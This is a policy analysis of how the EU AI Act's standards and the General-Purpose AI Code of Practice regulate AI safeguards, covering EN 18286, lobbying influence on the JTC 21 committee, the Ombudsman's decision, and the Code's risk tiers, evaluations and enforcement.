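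A developer can weaken a classifier after an auditor has certified it, and some of the requirements in EN 18286 would help with this. The standard requires a provider to review the consequences of planned changes, keep the documentation up to date and be able to identify each version of a system. An auditor could therefore find out which version was running on a given day, if the provider had kept honest records.

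However, the draft sets no required level of safety. Tests must be reproducible and follow best practice, but the provider itself defines the "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider also sets its own quality objectives and defines what counts as a breach of them once the product is in use.

Several provisions that would let other people challenge those choices are optional. A provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, and it "can" set up a process for reporting concerns about its role, with protection against reprisals. In standards, only "shall" creates a requirement, so a provider can ignore both provisions and still conform.

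The Commission expected providers to set many of the levels. Its 2025 request describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", yet it also allows specifications for processes and methods. For accuracy, the Commission asks for standards that require providers to select and declare their own metrics and levels, with fixed levels only where justified. The JRC brief expresses doubt, as do Pouget and colleagues, that drafters can set thresholds for every kind of system. A single error rate is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a device that detects falls by elderly people. The unfinished standards will therefore probably contain few numbers too, though they may give more detail on how providers must justify their own.

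### A filter that passes its test and fails in use

Some employers will try to misuse the hiring tool, for example to find out which applicants are pregnant. The company adds a filter to block such requests. Its engineers write 500 test requests, decide that the filter must block at least 90% of them, and find that it blocks 94%. (These numbers are invented.) They document the plan, the threshold and the result, as the standard requires. Once the tool is on sale, employers learn to ask which applicants will probably take a long leave within a year, and the filter lets nearly all of those requests through.

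An auditor would find the company's records in order. The auditor could object that the test was too easy, because the draft requires tests appropriate for foreseeable misuse. But the draft doesn't specify how varied the requests must be, or require someone other than the filter's designers to write them. The company could reply that it followed a documented method and met its own limit.

The presumption covers only the parts of the law listed in Annex ZA, the table that matches the standard to the law. In the draft, this annex lists all thirteen points of Article 17(1), Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and only the sentence of Article 11 that requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. The table omits the rest of Article 11, including the minimum contents of the documentation. The annex expressly excludes Article 17(2), which adjusts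 the quality system to the size of the company.

For the hiring company, the draft annex would work out like this once the Commission had cited the standard:

| Legal requirement | Is compliance presumed? |
|---|---|
| Procedures for testing the tool, Article 17(1)(d) | Yes |
| A system for monitoring the tool after sale, Article 72 | Yes |
| Documentation drawn up before sale and kept up to date, Article 11(1), first sentence | Yes |
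| A risk management system within the quality system, Article 17(1)(g) | Only if that system complies with Article 9 |
| An acceptable level of remaining risk, Article 9 | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15 | No |

An authority that thought the company's test procedures broke the Act would have to prove it. But if the authority doubted that the filter reduced the risk enough, the company would have to show that it did, and its certificate for EN 18286 would not be sufficient proof. The narrow annex prevents the company from gaining legal protection for the failed filter through good paperwork, but it also means that the first standard, after 41 months of work, does nothing to settle whether a safeguard is adequate.

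EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, so a tool that breaks the Act lacks quality by definition. The standard could reasonably be read to mean that a company with a useless filter doesn't conform. But an auditor would then have to decide whether the filter satisfies Article 9 before deciding whether the company satisfies the standard, so the standard would depend on the judgement it was meant to replace.

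Its publishers have promised more. CEN-CENELEC's approval notice tells consumers to expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", and its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything." An employer who reads this may well take conformity as evidence that the filter works.

The standard is more useful after the failure. Once complaints arrive, the company must find the cause, check whether its other products have the same fault and correct it. If the misuse infringed rules that protect fundamental rights, the company must also report a serious incident. These steps could protect many later applicants, but not those who have already missed out on a job. Waiting to learn from the first serious failure would be much worse for a filter meant to prevent help with biological weapons.

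No one outside the company has to examine the filter before the sale either, because the Act lets providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The rules are stricter for AI in products such as medical devices. Naderi and colleagues explain that a notified body assesses the quality system and technical documentation for these products and must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. TÜV Rheinland had no duty to run such tests at PIP.

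### Frontier models are outside its scope

The Commission requested EN 18286 only for high-risk systems, so the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Article 55 duties of providers of models with systemic risk. The draft's Annex ZA doesn't mention those duties, and the 2026 postponement doesn't affect them.

Anthropic could still adopt the standard's routines for its models, and some, such as the rules on tracking changes, would probably be useful. But a certificate would mean little. Naderi and colleagues checked, clause by clause, how much of the standard a provider without high-risk systems could use. They found that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of it, another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% would lose its content. They warn that certifying such a provider's quality "collapses toward an empty statement", because EN 18286 defines quality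 as meeting legal requirements that don't apply to that provider.

The standard does apply indirectly to general-purpose models when another company builds one into a high-risk product. If the hiring tool runs on Fable 5.1, its maker must set criteria for choosing suppliers and check that what they supply meets its requirements. The Omnibus also requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier specifies the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The agreement may help the maker find out how often the model misjudges older applicants. But the maker has little reason to ask how well the model's biology classifier works, and no power to make Anthropic improve it.

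## Who writes the AI Act's standards

EN 18286 lets each provider set the limits that its own product must meet. The drafters may have had good technical reasons for this, but many providers would have asked for the same thing, and employees of large AI companies sit on JTC 21, the committee that wrote the standard. Critics suspect capture, in which the people bound by a rule shape it to serve their own interests over the public's.

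The most persistent critic is Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying in the EU. It published a report on JTC 21 in January 2025. That July it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She decided the case on 25 November 2026.

### Two counts of the same committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its secretariat did not answer a request for one from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. For the group's report *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers instead searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part. They added people named in others' posts and a few from online profiles for talks and conferences, which brought the total to 143.

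| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's main finding was that 55% of the members it had identified represent business, counting both corporations and consultancies. More than half of the corporate members work for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

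At first the European Commission more or less agreed. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it wrote that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It put the membership at more than 200 but had no official figures on whom the members represented.

The European Commission described the committee differently in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It said the results of a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission said it still held no official statistics. Its officials can see a list of members on the standards bodies' online platform, but the list shows only which national body appointed each person, not who employs them.

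Both counts could be roughly right, because Corporate Europe Observatory's majority depends on the consultants. A self-employed consultant could reasonably have answered the questionnaire as an independent, and if as few as seven of the 24 did so, the majority would disappear. The campaigners count consultants as business because clients may be paying them to speak. Consultants don't have to name their clients, so an outsider can't tell how each consultant should be counted.

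The questionnaire was probably the better survey, since it went to the whole committee. A LinkedIn search finds people who advertise their membership, and consultants have a commercial reason to do that. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered the questionnaire, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The Commission left that figure out of its reply. If just over half of the 146 came from outside industry, that is about 74 people. Outsiders would then be 38% of the committee if everyone who didn't answer worked in industry, and 63% if none of them did.

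A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and that at most five write the standards.

### The cost of taking part

Experts join JTC 21 mainly through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee, and they typically pay for their own travel. The national bodies vote on the drafts, and a company with offices in several EU countries can join the body in each country. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry makes up more than half of the French AI committee and civil society makes up 4%. Britain still takes part, and two of its committee's 89 members come from civil society.

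Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee agreed on, though an active member can do a lot to shape it. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary.

Working on standards takes time as well as money. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (2025), James White and Stefan Larsson of Lund University argue that what people give up to spend time on standards helps to keep civil society's involvement low, and that academics should take part much more than they do. One person from a non-profit organisation told campaigners that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

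The EU tries to offset these costs. It funds four organisations that have a right to take part in European standardisation but no vote. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these figures, which are yearly averages for their work on all standards, not only those for AI:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group behind EN 18286 |
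| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants have had some effect, since two of the four bodies lead groups in the committee. But SBS represents small companies, and one that sells AI may want light rules as much as Microsoft does. ETUC's representative described following the AI standards as a full-time job, and ETUC's grant has to cover every other subject as well. The Commission accepts that the four bodies still struggle with long procedures and the cost of taking part.

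Attendance records and comment logs would show whether cost gives companies an advantage. If unions and consumer groups commented on far fewer drafts than large companies did, and on more drafts when their grants rose, cost would be the likely explanation. The Commission reports that funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and that the four bodies took part in more technical work, but it does not report how often drafters accepted their comments. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes a similar distinction between being present and having an impact.

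### Scarce expertise

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work. Companies are also the main users of the finished standards. The argument about expertise is fair, since a committee without anyone who had built a misuse classifier would probably write a bad test for one.

The same knowledge gives companies a head start. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

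The clearest attempt the campaigners describe concerned the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sat on both committees said large American technology companies had pushed for it to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it at international level and was also its editor at JTC 21. The push failed when JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

That is evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which big companies get what they want because they have the most people. But the loss was only partial, since EN 18286 reuses many of the older standard's clauses, and the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected companies of causing delays on purpose, but they gave no proof, and a real disagreement about the text would also have taken time.

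Showing that companies exploited their expertise would require comparing the finished standard with the policies they already had. Similar wording would not be enough, because a company may have had the best method. The stronger evidence would be that the drafters dropped a workable alternative from someone with no stake in the result and gave no technical reason.

This problem would be worse in a standard for frontier safeguards. Many companies and universities can judge software that ranks job applicants, but few organisations have run a classifier against biological misuse on a model with millions of users. JTC 21 would need those organisations' help to write the hypothetical rule of 99 attempts in 100, and they would also have to meet it.

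### Consensus and weak wording

Drafting groups work by consensus, so a company that dislikes a requirement can keep objecting until the others settle for a recommendation, with "should" in place of "shall".

The expert who sat on both committees said that this had happened at international level, where lobbying often limited AI standards to recommendations because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". European drafters then inherit those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards being developed in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Corporate representatives had edited six of seven international standards with a named editor.

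Weak wording in a standard can result from technical difficulty as well as industry capture. The Commission's researchers doubt that drafters can set one threshold for every kind of system, and a committee made up entirely of consumer groups might have reached the same view. Successive drafts would help distinguish these causes if they showed who had asked for each change. Repeated changes from "shall" to "should" after companies objected without giving a technical reason would suggest capture.

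The national bodies can also overrule the drafters. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the draft then failed its public enquiry. ETUC reports that too few national members voted for it, that those members represented too little of the population, and that the enquiry drew 1,288 comments. The drafters revised the text before the final vote.

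This vote meant that EN 18286 could not use the fast track, and it is good evidence that a drafting group cannot simply push its text through. But the result doesn't show whether the countries that voted no wanted stricter or looser rules. Either is possible, because companies and their critics both work through national committees.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes that the Commission use common specifications for safety and rights concerns that the standards miss, and that a public benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. This would avoid the need for consensus among companies, though the benchmarking institute would have to recruit its experts from the same small field.

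### What the committee keeps confidential

Secrecy hides evidence of whether a standard has been weakened, though it does not weaken the standard by itself. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries made very similar points. This looked like a consensus, but the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Speakers are identified only by name and country, so a newcomer might not have noticed the connection.

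Under the committee's code of conduct, participants promise not to reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants when they use information that is not in the official minutes and do not have consent. The campaigners quote this promise without its conditions, which makes it seem a little broader than it is in the full text given by the European Commission. But at least one participant thought the rules barred even discussing who was on the committee. Separate rules keep working documents within the standards bodies.

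In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission answered that the department concerned did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask it to reconsider. Yet the Commission had said in January that minutes go onto the standards bodies' platform after each meeting. Five officials in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act can open JTC 21's folders there, but the Commission treats the documents as belonging to CEN and CENELEC.

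The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws. They ask the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open minutes and working documents to the public. The Commission objects that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same requirement would shut AI providers out of JTC 21. It adds that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

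The objection about conflicts of interest is sound, but it doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, since a Microsoft engineer could stay on the committee with "Microsoft" beside their name. The business argument carries some weight for drafts, because the standards bodies sell the finished text, but very little for a list of members. Such a list would also be the easiest way to test the story about the line manager.

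### The two court rulings behind the complaint

The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, October 2016), the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law because of its legal effects, even though a private body had written it. The Court also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

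The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, doubted that this was consistent with the judgment. She asked the Commission to explain in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that it must monitor the work, which seven of its officials follow, and check the final drafts, but that the standards bodies decide the technical content.

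The other judgment is *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* recounts how two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should have free access to the law and these standards form part of it.

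A standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the European Commission argues that a draft is not yet part of EU law and that the public has no right to it under the 2024 judgment. The Commission applies the same reasoning to minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. It says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

EN 18286 has had legal effect since October 2026, so by this reasoning the public is now entitled to its text. But the Commission will never cite the minutes of a meeting, so under its argument the record of how JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 would stay closed permanently, however important the standard is. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas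 or lists of participants. The Commission's reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

Outsiders can read and comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, as they did for EN 18286. But they cannot see who proposed a clause or what the drafters considered and rejected.

### The Ombudsman's decision

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and was working to involve more of civil society. She also found that the Commission gives the standards a "meaningful substantive review" before approving them.

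Although the European Ombudsman found in the Commission's favour, she urged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. Her office's announcement of the decision, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gave this more prominence than the finding. The Commission is free to ignore the suggestions, since the Ombudsman cannot give it orders.

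The decision is a success for the Commission, but it does not settle whether companies have captured JTC 21. Anjinho examined the Commission's conduct, and even a well-run Commission could receive a standard that companies had shaped in their favour. The Commission's review would catch some of this, as its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests. The Commission has also kept the review of AI standards in-house. It had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards, and Ernst & Young has several people on JTC 21.

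A standard that set too low a level of protection would be harder to catch. Officials compare a standard with the Act and with their own request, but neither specifies many levels of protection, so a standard that required too little could still pass.

The rules on openness may change. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the proposal's new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late for the main AI standards if CEN and CENELEC finish them on schedule.

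### Access to the drafting of the Code of Practice

The makers of frontier models have had more to gain from the EU's Code of Practice than from JTC 21, because the Code covers their duties and the committee's current standards do not. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in January 2025 that the Code's drafting was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21's work. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part, but only the model providers were to have dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs leading the work.

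Corporate Europe Observatory returned to the subject with the campaign organisation LobbyControl in *Coded for Privileged Access*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the two groups' conclusion that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

Two of the chairs, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, had defended the first draft by arguing that it would make providers, most of them from outside Europe, follow some basic rules and reduce risks "they are uniquely placed to address". Their argument does not address the complaint about access, but it suggests why the chairs would want to talk to providers. A drafter who has never seen how a company protects its model weights needs to ask someone who has. The chairs also came largely from universities, whereas at JTC 21 an employee of a company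 that must follow a standard can edit it.

Talking to providers alone is harder to justify, because a consumer group or an independent security researcher could have challenged a company that called a safeguard impractical. A private workshop gives a company an opportunity to weaken the text, but that does not prove the company succeeded. Proving it would require comparing what providers asked for with what changed between drafts, and doing the same for civil society's requests. Outsiders can at least attempt this for the Code, because its first draft came out in November 2024, well before the final text. For JTC 21's standards, they would first need to see the working drafts.

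## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, when no harmonised standard covered them. The legislators had planned for this gap by providing for codes of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate these codes, and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after that deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

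The Code contains twelve commitments in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright have one commitment each and apply to all general-purpose models. The other ten are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Only this chapter deals with whether safeguards are adequate.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, nine of them for the Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) contains the final text and a statement by these nine, who included Zacherl. They write that the work took nine months and several rounds of drafts, with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts.

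EN 18286 took 41 months. The Code was probably faster because the chairs could choose between conflicting comments without the consensus and national votes that JTC 21 needs. But this gave a few people a lot of influence over the text. The nine consider their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, which may be true, but they are not neutral about their own work.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

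### What the Commission found adequate

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission published an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of general-purpose models. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also found the Code adequate.

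This finding is about the Code's text, and means that a provider can address all of its duties under the two articles by following the Code. The Commission wasn't assessing any company's classifiers or security, and most of the models now on sale did not exist at the time, so a developer misuses the finding if it cites it as evidence that its own safeguards are good enough.

CADE also reports that the Code has no formal key performance indicators, although Article 56 calls for them "as appropriate". The Commission accepted this weakness because it thought the Code's reporting commitments were enough for the time being. An indicator such as the share of expert attacks that a classifier stops would have helped the AI Office compare providers, even without a minimum score.

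Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board originally assessed codes together. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus gave this task to the Commission, which takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so member states now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it. The Commission can also no longer approve codes, so it has no formal way to raise the Code's legal status.

Under Article 56, the Commission may still adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Unlike the common specifications under Article 41, these rules don't require the Commission to have requested a standard first. The Commission could therefore replace the Code without waiting for CEN and CENELEC, but it would first have to reverse its published opinion that the Code is adequate.

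### What following the Code proves

Following the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but, contrary to many summaries, does not give it a presumption of conformity. According to the Code's objectives, "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could follow every measure and still have a classifier that the AI Office considers too weak.

The wording of Measure 8.1 in the Code may have added to the confusion. The measure requires a provider to make clear who is responsible for managing risk, and it "is presumed to be fulfilled" if the provider organises its management in a certain way. For example, a committee of the board has to oversee risk, and the executive who monitors it must not also run research or products. This presumption covers one measure in a voluntary code and has no effect on the duties in the Act. The conditions describe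 a sensible division of jobs, but a provider can meet them even if its classifier fails.

The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the same commitment and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. This will help companies, but the Code was already unusually specific on the subject. Guidance on how large safety margins should be would probably help them more.

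Signing has practical advantages even without a presumption. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission takes commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also know which documents the AI Office expects from them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If this is right, the AI Office may measure Meta against the Code anyway, although the Act only requires Meta to have adequate means of compliance of its own.

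### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

The Safety and Security chapter lets each provider decide what risk is acceptable, but sets rules for how it makes and defends the decision. It first has to write a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces risk. Every framework must cover four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
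- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each of these, the provider defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold serves much the same purpose. The provider also describes in general terms which safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must explain why using the tiers in this way keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the provider's final approval.

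The provider must include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't say how large it should be.

The rules on testing are stricter. During development, the provider may run quick automated tests at times it chooses, but it must carry out a full assessment before release. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model. They need suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They must also attack the safeguards. A developer that tested its classifier on only a few hundred easy requests would break these rules. The draft of EN 18286 has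 much less detail on how hard a test must be.

If the provider determines the risks are acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

It then explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must justify why the risk is acceptable, state what would make that justification fail, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It must also contain the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did.

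The provider must send the AI Office its report by the day the model goes on the market, but doesn't need the office's approval to release it. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the provider sends an interim version with its justification. That three-week delay is long for a model like Fable 5.1, which Anthropic replaced after about ten weeks.

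### A model reaches a new tier

A hypothetical developer has a framework with three tiers for biological weapons. A model enters the third tier if volunteers with an undergraduate biology degree can use it to complete at least 40% of a set of tasks that normally need a specialist. For this tier, the developer wants classifiers that stop 95% of experts' attempts to get dangerous help. It adds a safety margin of three percentage points, which raises the target to 98%.

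Midway through the training of a new model, a quick test suggests it is approaching the third tier. The developer runs the full evaluation, and the volunteers complete 46% of the tasks. Since the model has reached the highest tier, the developer has to define a fourth one. The developer's classifiers stop only 97% of the attempts, so it can't release the model yet. Engineers improve the classifiers, which stop 98.5% in a second test, and the developer decides to release the model.

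| Question | Who judges |
|---|---|
| Where does the third tier begin? | The developer |
| Are 95% and a margin of three points enough? | The developer |
| Has the model reached the third tier? | The developer, with results from outside evaluators |
| Do the classifiers meet the target? | The developer, with results from outside evaluators |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The developer |
| Does the justification hold up? | The AI Office, usually after the model has gone on sale |

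Another developer could start its third tier at 60%. The same model would then stay in the second tier, perhaps with much weaker classifiers. Both developers could be following the Code, as long as they justified their figures.

The AI Office would see both frameworks and could ask the second developer why its tier starts so much higher, which is better than each company keeping its reasons to itself. But the comparison will rarely be this easy, because developers choose their own tests as well as their own limits, and 60% on one company's tasks may be harder to reach than 40% on another's. The public will see less than the AI Office, since the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

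The developer must also keep its justification up to date after launch. It must send the AI Office a new report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the justification, the developer must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed version.

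This rule could apply to a decision like Anthropic's loosening of the biology blocks on Fable 5. A company that thought such a change weakened its case would need to complete a new assessment before making it. If the company believed the blocks had mostly stopped harmless work, it could conclude that its case was as strong as before. The AI Office might disagree, but it would need to learn of the change and have the expertise to challenge it.

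### Outside evaluators

Providers must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is about as safe as one the provider has already assessed, or safer, which mostly helps companies that release smaller models. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The second applies if the provider searched early but found no one qualified, in which case it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

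The second exception is understandable, because few people can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But the provider decides who is qualified, using the Code's general criteria, and a provider that applied them very strictly could end up with no evaluators. It would have to explain this in its report, and the AI Office should be suspicious if competitors had found evaluators for similar models.

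The evaluators test the model but cannot stop its release. The provider only has to report whether and how their findings affected its decision. The evaluators must not depend financially on the provider, although the definition doesn't say whether a large evaluation fee counts as dependence. TÜV Rheinland was also formally independent of PIP while PIP was paying it.

In some ways these evaluators would be better placed than the auditors at PIP. After launch, providers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable model on sale. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Providers may not train their models on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They also can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.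 An evaluator who finds a way past a classifier can therefore tell the public, even if the provider's report to the AI Office described the classifier as adequate.

The provider still selects the evaluators, using criteria that it publishes. If the AI Office appointed a few of them, the provider would find it harder to avoid the toughest ones.

### Who decides what good practice is

The Code has few fixed requirements for safeguards against misuse. It mostly calls for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", which its glossary defines. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. "Best practice" means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks.

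Under these definitions, the Code's requirements change as the field advances. If researchers find a much better way to test classifiers, signatories can't defend an old method merely by showing that it was normal in 2025.

But the definition of best practice also lets the companies help set the standard they have to meet. If all of the largest developers tested their classifiers for two weeks, two weeks could become best practice, and a developer that tested for two months would look overcautious. The references to the state of the art are meant to prevent this, but they will do so only if someone outside the companies knows what the state of the art is and is willing to insist that companies meet it.

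That someone is mainly the AI Office. In July 2025 the nine chairs and vice-chairs praised its staff but warned there were too few. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and worried that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. They had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. However, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk, and estimates they cited suggest there could be hundreds of such models within a few years. Even if the office can question a dozen companies closely, it might do little more than file their reports if there were a hundred.

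### Why there is still no standard

In November 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the news service MLex, reported that the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models because it wanted to try out the Code first. Bertuzzi wrote that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030.

That date looks realistic. If the Commission asked for a standard on general-purpose models in January 2027, and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the Commission would cite the standard in mid-2030.

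There are good reasons to wait before setting a standard. JTC 21 struggled with the standards for high-risk systems partly because it had little established practice to write down, and the practice for frontier models is even newer. A few years of Model Reports could show which tests predict problems and which safeguards work. A premature standard would be harder to correct than the Code. CADE reports that the AI Office expects to coordinate updates to the Code at least every two years, and the nine chairs and vice-chairs also asked for a way to make emergency changes in rare cases.

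The main problem with delaying standards is that developers keep setting their own limits while the models become more dangerous. Without a standard, each company can also largely decide for itself what counts as the standardised testing that Article 55 requires. Companies have reason to complain too, because they can follow the whole Code and still not know whether the Commission will be satisfied. Bertuzzi adds that new technology and changes to the law could make the eventual standards less relevant. This risk could justify either starting soon or not developing standards at all.

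Waiting makes sense if the Commission uses the time to collect comparable results. Each provider defines its own tiers and runs many of its own tests, so several years of reports may not show what a reasonable limit would be. The Commission could ask every provider to run the same few safeguard tests alongside its own before any limit is settled, and a drafting committee could later use the results. The Code would allow a standard to take over gradually, because signatories recognise that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover parts of the Safety and Security chapter.

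### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office couldn't enforce any of these duties for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to make changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

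Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three new channels for information, one each for the public, companies that build on someone else's model, and whistleblowers. The nine chairs and vice-chairs had recommended a whistleblower channel. It could be especially useful for safeguards, because an employee may know that the classifier described in the Model Report isn't the one running on customers' traffic.

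The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and that the office had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Less formal contact continues through a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code.

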